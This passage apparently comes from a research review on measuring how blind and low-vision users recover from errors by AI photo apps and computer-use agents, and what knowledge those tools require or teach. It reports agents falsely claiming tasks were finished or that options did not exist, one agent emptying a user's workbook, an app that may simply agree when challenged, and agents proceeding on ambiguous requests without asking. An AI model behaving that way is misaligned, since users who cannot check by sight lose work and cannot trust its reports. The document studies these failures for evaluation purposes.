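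Abandoned tasks need to be counted separately because people who give up early make the average time misleadingly short. In *From Struggle to Success*, one participant stopped 2 minutes and 13 seconds into a set of tasks with a 20-minute limit. Lasting damage is any error that remains when the participant believes the task is over, such as a deleted paragraph or a message sent to the wrong person. It includes right answers that the participant made wrong while trying to correct them.

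### Two recovery rates from the same errors

Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors in a study, with these results.

| Stage | Errors | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the assistant | 100 | – |
| Noticed | 45 | 45% |
| Correctly diagnosed | 30 | 67% |
| Repaired | 24 | 80% |
| Repaired without sighted help | 18 | 75% |

Users recovered independently from 18% of all errors (18/100) and 40% of the errors they noticed (18/45). The first figure shows how well users are protected in practice, and the second shows how well they cope once they know there is a problem. Reporting only the 40% would hide the 55 errors that nobody noticed. Reporting only the 18% could lead designers to focus on repair tools, even though most of the unrecovered errors were never noticed.

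The two figures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the makers add a spoken warning, and users now notice 80 errors and repair 24 of them without help. Independent recovery rises from 18% to 24% of all errors but falls from 40% to 30% of those noticed, probably because the newly noticed errors are harder to fix. The warning has helped, but someone who saw only the second figure would think it had made recovery worse.

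People don't always follow the steps in order. Someone may take another photo out of habit and get the right answer without knowing what was wrong with the first photo. Researchers should count these lucky repairs separately, because the user may not be able to repeat them. They should also compare the actual repairs with what participants believed they had repaired. If participants thought they had repaired 29 errors but only 24 repairs worked, the other five errors are now harder to catch because the users have stopped looking for them.

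### Blaming the photo or the model

Users need to diagnose an error because the right fix depends on the cause. If the label was outside the picture, the user should take another photo. If the model misread a clear label, another photo of the same side may produce the same mistake, so the user would do better to scan the barcode.

*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) argues that users too often blame themselves when an AI description fails, which the researchers call a self-blame bias. They interviewed six people in the United States, five of them women, for 45 to 60 minutes each. All used screen readers and had experience with generative AI, and most were recruited through the National Federation of the Blind. One participant summed up failed descriptions as "garbage in, garbage out" and listed bad lighting and standing too close or too far away as causes. The researchers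 argue that users who blame themselves have no reason to scrutinize the model.

The evidence for a bias is thin. The paper covers the six interviews completed "so far". It supports the finding with quotations but does not report how many of the six participants blamed themselves or how often. Nobody examined the photos, so we don't know whether the participants were wrong to blame them.

Users who blamed the photo for an error may often have identified a real problem. In the tests by Garg and colleagues, GPT-4.1 got 1.5% of clean photos wrong and 25.1% of faulty ones. If half of a user's photos had faults, about 94% of the model's errors would come from the faulty half (25.1 / 26.6). But a model that names the wrong soup when it could have reported that the label was unreadable has also failed. The user's mistake is to blame only the photo and assume that the app would have reported it if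 it couldn't read the image.

To measure self-blame, researchers need errors whose cause they already know. They can prepare 20 wrong answers that a model gave from clear photos and 20 that it gave from photos with the label cut off. After each one, they tell the participant that the answer is wrong and ask, "What do you think went wrong, and what would you try next?" Researchers need both sets because clear photos alone would not show whether participants can tell the two causes apart. Suppose participants blame the photo for 12 of the 20 errors from clear photos and 16 of the 20 from photos with the label cut off. The self-blame rate is 60%, but participants blame the photo only slightly more often when it is at fault, so their main problem is telling the two causes apart.

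Users can start recovering from an error more easily when the assistant reports that it has failed, because they don't have to notice the error themselves. In the experiment by Hong and Kacorri, the app answered "Don't know" 216 times. Participants most often responded by turning the object to another side (119 times), moving the camera to another side (29) or moving the object somewhere else (23). They changed nothing only ten times. These are sensible repairs from people with no expertise in machine learning, but the counts don't show which ones worked. Participants also had to keep taking photos until the app gave a label, so the experiment could not measure how soon they would have given up at home.

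Diagnosis can be harder on a computer. *Coral* (2026), a study of a tool that describes changing screens, points out that a screen-reader user cannot always tell whether information is absent, has changed or is there but inaccessible. If a user cannot find the "Confirm" button on a booking page, the page may have no such button, the button may have been renamed, or the screen reader may be unable to reach it. An observer should record which of these the participant believes before the participant tries anything, since the first repair they choose often depends on that belief.

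### What prompting did and did not repair

*Say It My Way* provides the most detailed record of attempted repairs with a photo app. Eleven blind people, four of them totally blind, used Be My AI for five tasks in a laboratory and then kept a diary of using it for ten days in their daily lives. They produced 418 interactions, 55 in the laboratory and 363 in the diary. The researchers taught participants several prompting techniques for steering the app's replies, and participants developed others themselves.

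| Technique | Origin | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word feedback | Taught | "Helpful" | Too vague to steer the reply |
| Asking for a style | Taught | "Less details" | Used mainly to get shorter, more focused replies |
| Stating a purpose | Taught | Asking whether a food suits a low-carb diet | One user found that the purpose carried over to later photos |
| Giving a reason | Taught | Asking about cups near the soup, to avoid a spill | Only five people tried it in the laboratory |
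| Describing the object | Taught | "The sanitizer has the blue cap" | Useful only if the user knows what the object looks like |
| Splitting up the task | Invented | Asking first which shelf, then where on the shelf | Nine people used it in their diaries |
| Challenging the answer | Invented | "Does the price actually say $69.99?" | The app corrected itself, perhaps only to agree |
| Mentioning blindness | Invented | Saying that one cannot see the edges of the photo | The app described positions relative to nearby objects |
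| Announcing the next photo | Invented | Saying that the next picture will show a hand on a bottle | Lets the user ask which way to move the hand |

Prompting worked best when the app had the information but buried it or expressed it badly. A prompt could get the app to shorten a long description or replace "top left of the image" with a more useful landmark. When the photo lacked the information, users needed another photo. The published percentages imply that 58 diary interactions included a question that the first photos could not answer, and further photos resolved 38 of them (66%). One woman photographed a razor's packaging three times without capturing the instructions and gave up. Another tried many angles on a bottle and asked the app how to improve the picture, but still couldn't get a clear one. The app tended to give generic camera advice, such as holding the phone steady, when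 the problem was an object partly out of the frame.

Neither remedy worked for two other kinds of failure. The app avoided estimating measurements and distances, such as the size of a sofa or the depth of snow, even when a participant invited it to guess. People also could not correct errors they had no reason to suspect. One participant knew that a bag of salad could not have expired in February 2024, but a few others accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs.

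The researchers also grouped the diary interactions by length and by whether participants said they had succeeded. There were 286 short successes, with a median of two rounds of conversation, and 53 failures, with a median of three. The remaining 24 were long conversations with mixed results and a median of 10.5 rounds. These contained the most prompting techniques, but people turned to the techniques when the problem was already difficult, so this doesn't mean that they worked badly. Finding out which technique repairs an error would require giving the same error to many people and assigning the techniques at random.

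These figures also do not measure confirmed repairs, because participants judged success themselves and could not check the answers by sight. Their feedback was sometimes generous. In the laboratory, one woman told the app that its reply was helpful, although she had not been able to find the door using its replies alone.

Of the ways users can repair errors, challenging an answer most needs testing. The app had read the price of a dog bed as $699.90, and the participant's question included the price he expected, so a model that agrees with everything would have passed that test. Researchers can test both right and wrong answers, asking a neutral question ("Please read the price again") after half of the answers and suggesting a wrong price after the other half. Suppose challenges correct 15 of 20 wrong answers but also make eight of 80 right answers wrong. A user who challenged every answer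 would gain 15 right answers and lose eight, without knowing which changes were corrections.

All participants used versions 6.0 to 6.3 of Be My AI, which could not remember their preferences between conversations. Users might have to correct an assistant with memory less often, but it might also repeat a misunderstanding for weeks.

### What a user needs to know after an agent's mistake

A user can usually discard a photo app's wrong answer and start again, but a computer-use agent may already have changed something by the time it fails. In the OLLA diary study, the agent using GPT-5 left 431 of the 1,258 commands (34%) partly finished, after completing an average of 68% of the necessary steps. The user is then left with a document that matches neither the original nor the request. In one failure described by Kodandaram and colleagues, the agent created a new Excel sheet, did not detect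 that it had finished, and went on creating more.

To recover from this, a blind user needs to know four things.

| What the user must know | How to test it |
|---|---|
| What changed | Ask for a list of the changes and compare it with the agent's log |
| Where the keyboard focus is | Ask what pressing Enter would do now |
| What they can undo | Ask which changes they could reverse, then have them do it |
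| How to stop the agent | Time the gap between the decision to stop and the agent's last action |

Focus, the position on the screen that receives the next keystroke, is the item sighted researchers are most likely to overlook. An agent can move it anywhere, so a user who thinks they are in a search box may type over a spreadsheet cell. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) compared eight blind and low-vision people with eight sighted people on 60 computer tasks. During these tasks, switching between programs often reset the focus, and screen-reader users had to work out again where they were before continuing.

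The same blind and low-vision participants checked their own work carefully. They waited for the screen reader to finish, then repeated the action to confirm the result. This routine could do harm after an agent's mistake. For example, if the agent has already made a heading bold, pressing the shortcut again removes the bold. An observer should therefore note whether a check changed anything.

Users need to be able to stop the agent quickly. If it acts every two seconds and the user needs eight seconds to find the "Pause" button with a screen reader, it will take four more actions. A single shortcut that works from any program would be better, provided it still works while the agent is typing. Asking the user first can also prevent errors. One OLLA participant said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." This matters most for actions that nobody can reverse. Someone who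 doubts a photo app can call a volunteer instead, but *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* points out that this no longer helps once an agent has sent a message.

An agent's report that it has finished does not reliably confirm that an error has been repaired. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people a web agent based on GPT-4 for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but only 189 of them (39%) were correct. It had failed in 113 cases. In the other 182, the request had left something open, such as the travel date or which of several equally cheap products to buy, and the agent had gone ahead without asking. Newer agents are more capable, but any of them may still wrongly report that it has carried out a command, including "undo that".

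The participants asked for audible updates and an explicit confirmation at the end. Peng and colleagues then built an agent, Morae, that plays different sounds for clicking, typing and finishing, pauses when the user needs to make a decision, and can have a second model check the result. Ten other blind and low-vision people rated their awareness of results at 6.4 out of 7 with Morae and 4.6 with OpenAI's Operator. Operator worked in a remote browser that users could not inspect with their own screen readers, and one participant often felt unsure whether changes had taken effect. These ratings show only what participants believed, so to test their awareness a researcher would still have to ask them what was in the calendar and then check it.

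### Guidance that knows where the user is stuck

An alternative is to leave the user in control and give better help when something goes wrong. *From Struggle to Success* presents AskEase, an assistant built on GPT-5 that works inside the NVDA screen reader. The user asks how to do something, gets numbered keyboard steps, and can use shortcuts to move through them without leaving the document.

If a step doesn't work, the user presses another shortcut, and AskEase sends the model context about the problem. This includes a screenshot with the focused item outlined in red, the conversation so far, the step the user was on, and a record of recent keystrokes and screen-reader speech. The model can use this record to work out whether the user pressed the wrong keys, pressed the right keys without effect, or heard something that didn't match the instructions. The user doesn't have to explain any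 of this, which helps if they don't know what went wrong.

The researchers compared AskEase with people's usual tools, such as search engines and chatbots. Each of the 12 blind participants worked in either Word or Excel and tried two unfamiliar tasks with AskEase and two with their own tools. They completed 18 of 24 tasks with AskEase and 6 of 24 with their usual tools. Nine people did better with AskEase, two did equally well and one did worse. Three gave up early with their usual tools, and nobody did with AskEase. Participants also reported less effort and frustration with AskEase.

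This is good evidence that AskEase helps people finish unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't measure recovery separately. AskEase also gave better first instructions, so people may have finished more tasks because fewer things went wrong. Participants did use it for recovery. They pressed the shortcut for a stalled step about 26 times, and 12 of their 63 typed questions asked whether they were in the right place or why something had failed. The paper doesn't report how many of those requests led to a successful recovery.

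A separate test by the researchers comes closer to measuring a repair rate. Two of them, both beginners with NVDA, switched off the display and tried 45 tasks, starting each from a set position. They completed 18 tasks from the first instructions. Of the 27 that stalled, they completed 25 (93%) after one to three requests for adapted help. (The total is 43 of 45, or 95.6%, although the paper prints 96.6%.) These errors were easy to notice because a step was impossible to follow. In the user study, AskEase made a less obvious error when it suggested an Excel formula that pointed to the wrong cell, since such a formula can still produce a believable number.

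The one participant who did worse with AskEase than with his usual tool shows why lasting damage needs its own measure. He was a programmer who normally used a coding agent. The agent finished both Excel tasks in just under eight minutes, the fastest time in the study, but it turned his workbook into an empty file along the way, and he could continue only after making a copy by hand. A table of success and speed would show a perfect run, even though someone without his experience might have lost the data.

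### Starting from a fixed broken state

Recovery times are hard to compare when one participant has to delete a stray word and another has to rebuild a table. As with planted errors, researchers can solve this by giving everyone the same mistake. Kodandaram and colleagues set a partial precedent by opening a fresh copy of the program before each replayed command, as did the AskEase test by beginning each task from a set focus. The test proposed below goes further by starting after the mistake, but nobody has tested it.

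In one example, a club's workbook has a sheet of membership fees for each month. The user asks the agent to add a sheet called "Totals" and return to the March sheet. In the broken state, the agent has added "Totals" and two blank sheets, changed one member's fee from 25 to 250, left the focus on the last blank sheet, and said that it has finished.

1. Let participants explore the correct workbook for five minutes and tell them what the agent will do. Otherwise they would be repairing a stranger's file, which is harder than repairing their own.
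2. Create the broken state with a script that sends the same keystrokes each time. Opening a damaged file that someone saved earlier would be simpler, but it would have no undo history. The script also lets people use their own computer and screen-reader settings.
3. Ask participants to get the workbook ready for the treasurer, without mentioning an error. Record what they notice in the first five minutes.
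4. Then tell everyone exactly what is wrong. Without this step, only people who notice errors can show whether they can repair them, and they may be the most skilled.
5. Before they start the repair, ask what changed, where the focus is and what they can undo.
6. Give them 15 minutes, with a sighted helper available by telephone. Log the time, requests to the assistant and calls for help.
7. When they say they have finished, ask how sure they are. Then compare the whole workbook with the correct version, including the cells that the agent never touched.

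Each participant should face several states, including one with no error and one with an irreversible mistake, such as an email already sent to a dummy address. The error-free state shows whether people damage good work by trying to repair it. The right response to the irreversible mistake is to recognise that it can't be undone and write a correction. To compare two assistants, researchers need matched pairs of states.

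The same method works for photo apps. Every participant gets the same tin, the same stored photo with half the label missing, and the same wrong answer, then continues with the live app. Their interactions will differ from then on, but they all start from the same error, so a large difference in recovery is easier to interpret.

Such a test measures how well people recover from errors, but not how often they will have to. Suppose one agent makes a mistake in ten of every 100 tasks and users recover from 80% of its mistakes, while another makes a mistake in four of every 100 and users recover from 30%. The first agent leaves two mistakes unrepaired and the second about three. But if each recovery takes six minutes, users of the first agent spend 48 minutes on successful repairs, compared with about seven for the second. Which agent is better depends on how serious the unrepaired mistakes are,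 since a missed hospital appointment matters more than a misplaced heading.

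## Measuring whether the assistant reduces or adds to the technical knowledge needed

Recovering from a computer-use agent's mistake can take the same knowledge that the agent was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone who asks an agent to set a page margin doesn't have to learn Word's menus, but they do have to word the request well, judge whether the agent can handle it, and check the result. Similarly, someone who uses a photo app to tell tins apart doesn't need another way to do it, but they do have to learn to aim a camera. An evaluation should therefore count both what users need to know to use an assistant and what they no longer need to know because of it.

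### What someone must know to set a margin

Suppose a blind student must submit an essay with a left margin of 3.5 centimetres, which is not one of Word's preset margins. She can set it herself or ask an agent to do it. The table lists what she needs to know in each case. The list and the measures based on it are untested proposals.

| What she must know | By hand | Agent works, no check | Agent works, she checks | Agent fails, she finishes |
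|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word can set a margin to an exact size | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The setting is in a dialog box behind the Margins menu | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Which keys open that dialog box | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| How to move between the fields of a dialog box and hear their values | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| A change takes effect only after she chooses OK | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| How to start the agent and give it a command | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
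| How to word a request so that the agent does not pick a ready-made margin | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to tell that the agent has stopped | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent may wrongly report that it has finished or that an option does not exist | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The user needs one fewer item of technical knowledge than she would by hand if she accepts the agent's report, but three more if she checks the margin herself, because she then has to open the dialog box she was trying to avoid.

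A single task makes the agent look worse than it is, since she learns to start it once and then uses that knowledge everywhere. The first three items in the table apply only to margins, and the other six apply to many tasks. For a series of similar tasks,

knowledge needed = number of tasks × items specific to each task + general items.

For 20 tasks, she needs 20 × 3 + 2 = 62 items if she works by hand, 20 × 1 + 3 = 23 if she uses an agent without checking its work, and 20 × 3 + 5 = 65 if she checks it. Almost all of the reduction comes from not checking. But if one screen-reader command read out the setting she had asked for, she could check every task and need only 20 × 1 + 5 = 25 items. Easy independent checks may reduce the knowledge she needs more than a more capable agent would.

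The items of knowledge a task requires are not equally hard to learn. A user can learn in a minute which shortcut starts the agent, but may need months to learn which of its reports to doubt. Counting hints is a fairer measure than counting items. When a participant asks for help or makes no progress for two minutes, the observer supplies one missing item from the list of required knowledge and records it. Suppose a beginner needs four hints without the agent and two with it, while an expert needs none without it and one with it. The agent then requires less knowledge that the beginner lacks, but more that the expert lacks.

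*From Struggle to Success* shows how much a good request depends on knowing the right words. One participant wanted seven-digit numbers with leading zeros in an Excel column. She called the column "rows" and asked how to make the numbers "start with 0", so AskEase explained how to add a single zero to each. Another participant didn't tell an ordinary chatbot which program she was using and got instructions for three or four text editors. With their usual tools, only two of the 12 participants mentioned their screen reader or asked for non-visual instructions. Even keyboard instructions assume some knowledge. One participant had trouble with "Alt+H, N" because she wasn't told to press the keys one after another.

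### What OLLA could and could not do

The OLLA diary study is the best evidence on how often a blind user would need to fall back on their own technical knowledge. OLLA runs in the background and opens with a keyboard shortcut. At each step, the model receives the user's command, a screenshot, the recent history, and a list of the controls that Windows makes available to other programs. The model chooses one action, then OLLA carries it out and gives audio feedback. Kodandaram and colleagues built OLLA because existing agents are designed for users who can watch the screen. Their results therefore apply to models used through an accessible interface, and a blind person using the model makers' own products might do worse.

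Participants used OLLA in 12 programs, most often to edit documents (302 of the 1,258 commands) and work on spreadsheets (214). Another 154 commands changed a program's settings and 122 dealt with technical problems. These two kinds of task usually require the most technical knowledge.

Four annotators first did each task to find the shortest sequence of necessary steps. They then independently judged each attempt a success if it completed the whole task, a partial completion if it achieved at least one necessary step, or a failure if it made no valid progress, produced a wrong outcome or got stuck in a loop. Their agreement was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and they settled differences by discussion.

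| Model | Success | Partial completion | Failure | Steps done in partial completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 60.6% |
| UI-TARS | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 53.0% |

GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet was not statistically significant. The conditions also differed, since GPT-5 worked on the participants' own computers and the other four models worked in fresh copies of each program. Companies have since released stronger models.

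The 68.3% figure leaves out the 166 commands on which GPT-5 failed outright. If those count as zero progress, the average over all 597 unsuccessful attempts is 431 × 68.3% / 597, or about 49%. The agent also often stopped at the hardest step, such as finding a hidden dialog box, so a user who takes over after two-thirds of the steps may still have the hardest one left to do.

The table lists the main causes of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts and the knowledge a user would need to fix each one. Annotators could give an attempt more than one label. The last column is an inference from the examples.

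| Cause | Attempts | Example | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on a control that was not there | 147 | Looked for "Protect Document" on the Home tab | It is on the Review tab |
| Missed an option behind a menu or dialog box | 128 | Stopped at the edge of the visible grid when asked for a table of 15 by 15 | Another menu item allows larger tables |
| Followed a familiar procedure that did not fit | 102 | Went to the Review tab to insert a comment | The button was on the Home tab |
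| Chose a common default | 68 | Inserted a flat pie chart instead of a 3D one | How to find out the chart's type |
| Lost track of what came before | 61 | Could not return to the previous sheet | Which sheet that was |
| Failed to carry work between programs | 44 | Copied an Excel chart but did not switch to Word | The chart is still on the clipboard |
| Got an exact instruction wrong | 35 | Wrote an incomplete formula for an average | How to read and correct a formula |

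In 89 of the 431 partial completions, the agent dropped one of the user's requirements, for example by changing the font but not its size. In 76, it did not recognise when to stop. It also sometimes missed the last action, such as pressing "Save" after choosing the PDF format.

In the most worrying example, the agent did not find the custom margin setting and told the user that Word had no such option. The student in the example above could reject that report only if she already knew that Word can set an exact margin. Someone who had always left margins to the agent would probably believe it.

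Users also need to predict which requests will fail, which is hard without knowing the menus. OLLA could change the margin to "narrow", an option that appears as soon as the Margins menu opens, but it failed on custom margins, which are one level deeper. The two requests sound equally simple, and the difference between them depends on the screen layout, which people use the assistant to avoid learning.

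Some participants decided for themselves what not to try, avoiding tasks in OneNote that had failed in Word. Their caution had some basis, since GPT-5 succeeded on 53% of commands in Word and only 35% in OneNote. However, nobody knows how many of the avoided tasks would have worked.

In the closing interviews, participants wanted the agent to do more than complete tasks for them. One said, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me." Another wanted it to tell him where he was and what his options were when he got stuck. A self-rated beginner hoped it could explain how a program was organised so that "I can learn to do it myself the next time." The study did not test whether anyone had learned anything, but it released its data without names. Comparing the success rates of the two self-rated beginners, three intermediate users and three experts would give a first, rough indication of whether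 OLLA worked as well for the people who knew least.

### Agents without a mouse or a full view of the screen

An agent could teach by example if it worked the way its user does, because a blind user can later repeat a sequence of keys but not a click on a point of the screen. *A11y-CUA Dataset* tests whether agents can work like this by giving them the same 60 Windows tasks that eight sighted and eight blind or low-vision people had attempted, such as making a bar chart in Excel or adding a frying pan to a shopping cart.

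| Who did the tasks | Success | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99% | 92 s |
| Blind and low-vision people | About 85% | 211 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mouse and keyboard | 78.3% | 325 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, screen magnified to 150% | 28.3% | 1,072 s |

An open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, succeeded on 20% of the tasks with a mouse and on none in the other two conditions.

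The researchers call the keyboard-only version a screen-reader agent, but the name is misleading. A screen reader was running, but the agent received none of its speech and could see the whole screen, whereas a blind person would hear the speech without seeing the screen. The result shows that the model was bad at working without a mouse, and it might have done better with the screen reader's output. The magnified result is less certain, because one passage of the paper reports only two successes for that agent, while 28.3% of 60 is about 17.

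Even when the keyboard-only agent succeeded, its steps were often a poor example for learners. For tasks such as compressing a folder, the agent typed long text commands, while the blind participants went to the folder and explored its options. It also tended to skip the last step, such as pressing "Save", so a learner who copied it would lose their work.

Missing technical knowledge can stop blind users from completing a task that sighted users can do without it. In one task, participants had to record a selected part of the screen. All eight sighted participants did this by dragging the mouse, but all eight blind and low-vision participants failed because the keyboard method used complex shortcuts they did not know. An agent could have helped by making the selection or just by telling them which keys to press. The participants said they would welcome such suggestions and an agent that takes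 over routine steps when invited, describes what it is doing and makes its actions easy to undo.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 78% of these tasks, while the newer Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 48.5% of the commands in the OLLA study. Researchers wrote Sonnet 4.5's instructions, often naming the exact file and folder, while OLLA's users wrote their own. The two studies also gave the models different ways of controlling the computer, so wording explains only part of the gap. Still, a success rate on carefully written tasks can't substitute for the rate that users will get with their own requests.

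### What users believe about how the assistant works

Users need some idea of how an assistant works to judge its limits. Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind people about chatbots and Be My AI between January and March 2024 for *I look at it as the king of knowledge*. The interviews are out of date because the tools have changed so much, but they still show how people form beliefs about how an assistant works and what those beliefs lead to.

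Participants demonstrated a chatbot and explained how they thought it produced its answers. The researchers avoided terms such as "training data" and asked most about answers that had surprised people, since surprise tends to reveal assumptions. Most participants thought the chatbot looked things up on the internet, including users of ChatGPT 3.5, which had no internet access. Others imagined an enormous database, and one of them concluded that if ChatGPT didn't have an answer, she wouldn't find one anywhere. Only four described a machine that predicts words, and all four had programming experience or a partner in the technology industry.

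These beliefs affected what people checked. Those who pictured a search engine or a database expected the tools to be good at factual questions, and one participant said that when a chatbot named its sources, "I don't have to fact check." Poor accessibility caused other mistaken beliefs. ChatGPT's buttons for rating an answer had no labels, so many participants did not know they existed. Some typed corrections into the conversation instead, such as telling the chatbot not to pity blind people, and hoped it would learn from them.

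Using the inaccessible pages also required knowledge unrelated to AI. ChatGPT had no shortcut for moving between answers, but screen readers announced the icon beside each message as a graphic, so experienced users worked out that they could jump between messages with the command for finding the next graphic. Yet ChatGPT could also make other knowledge much easier to get. One man who had struggled for years to learn programming said he had learned more from ChatGPT in a year than in the previous 20.

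A belief that was wrong about ChatGPT 3.5, which did not search the web, may be right about a chatbot that does, so researchers need to score users' beliefs against the product they are testing. One way is to ask users to predict how the product will behave, using questions whose answers anyone can check, such as "If you correct it today, will it remember in a new conversation tomorrow?" or "If it tells you that an option isn't in a menu, how often is that true?"

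The order of the questions matters too. In more recent interviews for *Coral*, researchers asked 11 screen-reader users what they do on a website they have never visited before asking about their "mental model", so that the term would not shape the earlier answers. Participants relied on what they knew of a site if it was familiar, and on patterns they had met elsewhere if it was new. Someone who has learned only one program's keystrokes may have few such patterns, which is a good reason to include an unfamiliar program in any test of learning.

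### What people know once the assistant is gone

The participants in *From Struggle to Success* believed AskEase was teaching them. After a single guided run, one expected to be able to handle a similar problem alone. Nobody tested these beliefs later, and a recent experiment suggests such impressions are unreliable.

In *Q&A or Document-Based?*, Cipriano, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 16 screen-reader users to learn about two fictional worlds, so that nobody could know the answers beforehand. Each world had 25 documents on subjects such as its history and government. Participants explored one world by reading linked pages and the other by questioning a chatbot that used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had access only to that world's documents. The researchers varied the order of the methods and the worlds, and held the sessions on separate days.

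After each exploration, the researchers took the pages or the chatbot away. Each participant described the world as if to a friend. A researcher turned the description into a map of topics and connections, and the two checked it together. Finally, participants had to use what they had learned, for instance by proposing a policy on the world's kinship laws.

| Average per person | Documents | Chatbot |
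|---|---|---|
| Main topics in the map | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| Subtopics | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Errors | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Error rate | 12% | 26% |

The difference in subtopics was small enough to be chance. The chatbot maps had denser connections between topics, which fits the way a chatbot draws on several documents in one answer. Six people could not give a coherent answer to the policy question in at least one session. Five of them failed in only one session, which was the chatbot session for four of the five.

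People often misjudged their own learning. Ten of the 16 thought they had learned more with the chatbot, but only five had. Nine felt more confident answering the policy question after using the chatbot, but none of the nine had done better with it. Cipriano and colleagues saw no false statements in the chatbot's answers, so hallucinations do not explain the extra errors. They suggest that people remembered more from reading because it took more effort, or that deciding what to ask used up attention they needed for learning.

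Participants could read the documents and feel their raised maps and diagrams, whereas the chatbot described these in words, so some of the documents' advantage may have come from touch rather than reading. The researchers also counted main topics by matching them to the documents, which may favour people who had learned the material in that arrangement. The test came straight after the exploration, so it does not measure what participants would remember a week later. Still, the method adapts easily to computer skills. Evaluators can remove the assistant, ask people to use what they learned, and compare the result with what they thought they had learned.

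### A design for testing knowledge and learning

The following design is assembled here from the studies above and some practical additions. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Recruit 12 beginners and 12 experts in one program, such as Word. Sort them by a short practical test, because people rate their own expertise by different standards.
2. Prepare three matched sets of five tasks. For each task, have a blind expert list what a person must know to do it by hand and with the assistant.
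3. In the first session, each participant does one set with the assistant and one by hand, and leaves the third untouched. There are six ways of assigning the three sets and two possible orders for the sets they practise. That makes 12 combinations, one for each person in a group.
4. Record every request for help, whom or what the participant asked, and which missing item the answer supplied. Count a task as done alone only if the participant needed no hints.
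5. Ask participants how many tasks from each set they expect to manage by themselves next week.
6. A week later, give them all three sets with new documents and no assistant. Ask whether they have practised or used an assistant in the meantime.
7. Then choose two tasks from each set and have participants do the equivalent in a program they have never used, again without the assistant.
8. Finally, let them try two further tasks in that program with the assistant. OLLA's habit of following Word's procedures in OneNote shows that an agent can also fail to adapt.

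The untouched set is important because people may do better in the second session simply from being more relaxed or familiar with the study. Suppose the beginners get these results.

| Set of tasks | Done alone in the first session | Done a week later, no assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Practised with the assistant | 80% | 35% |
| Practised by hand | 40% | 55% |
| Not practised | – | 30% |

The assistant doubled what participants could do in the first session. A week later, practice with the assistant had raised unaided scores by five points (from 30 to 35), while practice by hand had raised them by 25 (from 30 to 55). Evaluators need both sessions, because the first alone would have led them to recommend the assistant without reservation and the second alone might have led them to dismiss it.

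Comparing beginners with experts shows whether the assistant reduces or adds to the technical knowledge users need. Suppose that without the assistant, experts complete 90% of the tasks and beginners 40%. If the assistant raises those rates to 95% and 80%, the gap falls from 50 points to 15, and knowledge of Word matters much less. If it raises experts to 95% but leaves beginners at 40%, using the assistant itself requires knowledge that beginners lack. But experts who already complete 90% have little room to improve, so the tasks should be hard enough that experts often fail them without the assistant.

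Other patterns need more care.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Beginners do well with the assistant, but no better than on unpractised tasks a week later | It does the work without teaching, which is enough for as long as it is available |
| Beginners improve a week later, but not in the new program | It taught the keystrokes of one program |
| They improve in both | It taught something general, such as how menus and dialog boxes work |
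| Beginners need fewer hints about menus and more about wording requests | It exchanged one kind of knowledge for another, and the time spent learning each shows which is cheaper |
| Experts need more help with the assistant than without it | It interrupts people who already have a good method |
| People expect to manage far more tasks alone than they do | They mistake being helped for learning |

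With 12 people per group, only large differences will be clear, and the analysis has to account for each person contributing several results. One session is also too short to show whether people lose skills they already have. Testing for that would mean measuring experts' unaided work before and after several months with the assistant, and comparing the change with that of similar experts who did not have it.

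### Learning the skill or leaving it to the agent

Even a clear finding that users had forgotten how to set a margin would not settle whether the assistant had done harm.

One reason to keep the skill is that assistants can fail. OLLA left nearly half of its commands unfinished, and users who know the menus can complete the job themselves instead of finding someone to help. Without some knowledge of the program, users also have trouble telling whether an assistant has falsely reported a task as finished. They can lose access to an agent if a company changes its prices or an employer forbids it. Some people also want to understand what they are doing. In December, Georgia Tech (2026) reported on design sessions with five blind or low-vision high-school students who make music by writing code. The students wanted an assistant that would find problems in their code and explain possible solutions.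 When asked about an AI that wrote the entire song, one replied, "You won't learn anything." The researchers have not yet built the assistant the students wanted, so nobody knows how much it would teach them.

Sighted people often delegate work, as when a manager has an assistant format reports, and nobody asks them to prove they could do it alone. Blind users may have better reasons to delegate, since screen-reader users in *A11y-CUA Dataset* took more than twice as long as sighted users on the same tasks. Delegating to software can also reduce dependence on other people. Two participants in *From Struggle to Success* had often relied on others and hoped an AI assistant would free them from this. For them, a fair evaluation would compare using the assistant with asking a colleague for help, rather than with doing everything unaided.

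The two views conflict less once researchers ask people what they want from each task. Before the first session, participants can mark each task as "I want to learn this" or "I just want it done." A student may want to learn to set margins because she will need to do it every month, but have no wish to learn how to install a printer. If participants do poorly a week later on a task they wanted to learn, that counts against the assistant. Tasks they just wanted done can be judged by whether the work was right and whether they had another way to do it if the assistant failed.

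Evaluators should give less weight to a user's choice to delegate when it depends on a mistaken belief about what she is learning. Most participants in the experiment by Cipriano and colleagues thought the chatbot had taught them more, and most of them were wrong. If a user leaves formatting to an agent because it bores her, evaluators should respect that decision. But if she does so because she believes she is learning it along the way, she needs to see her own results from the test without the assistant before she decides.
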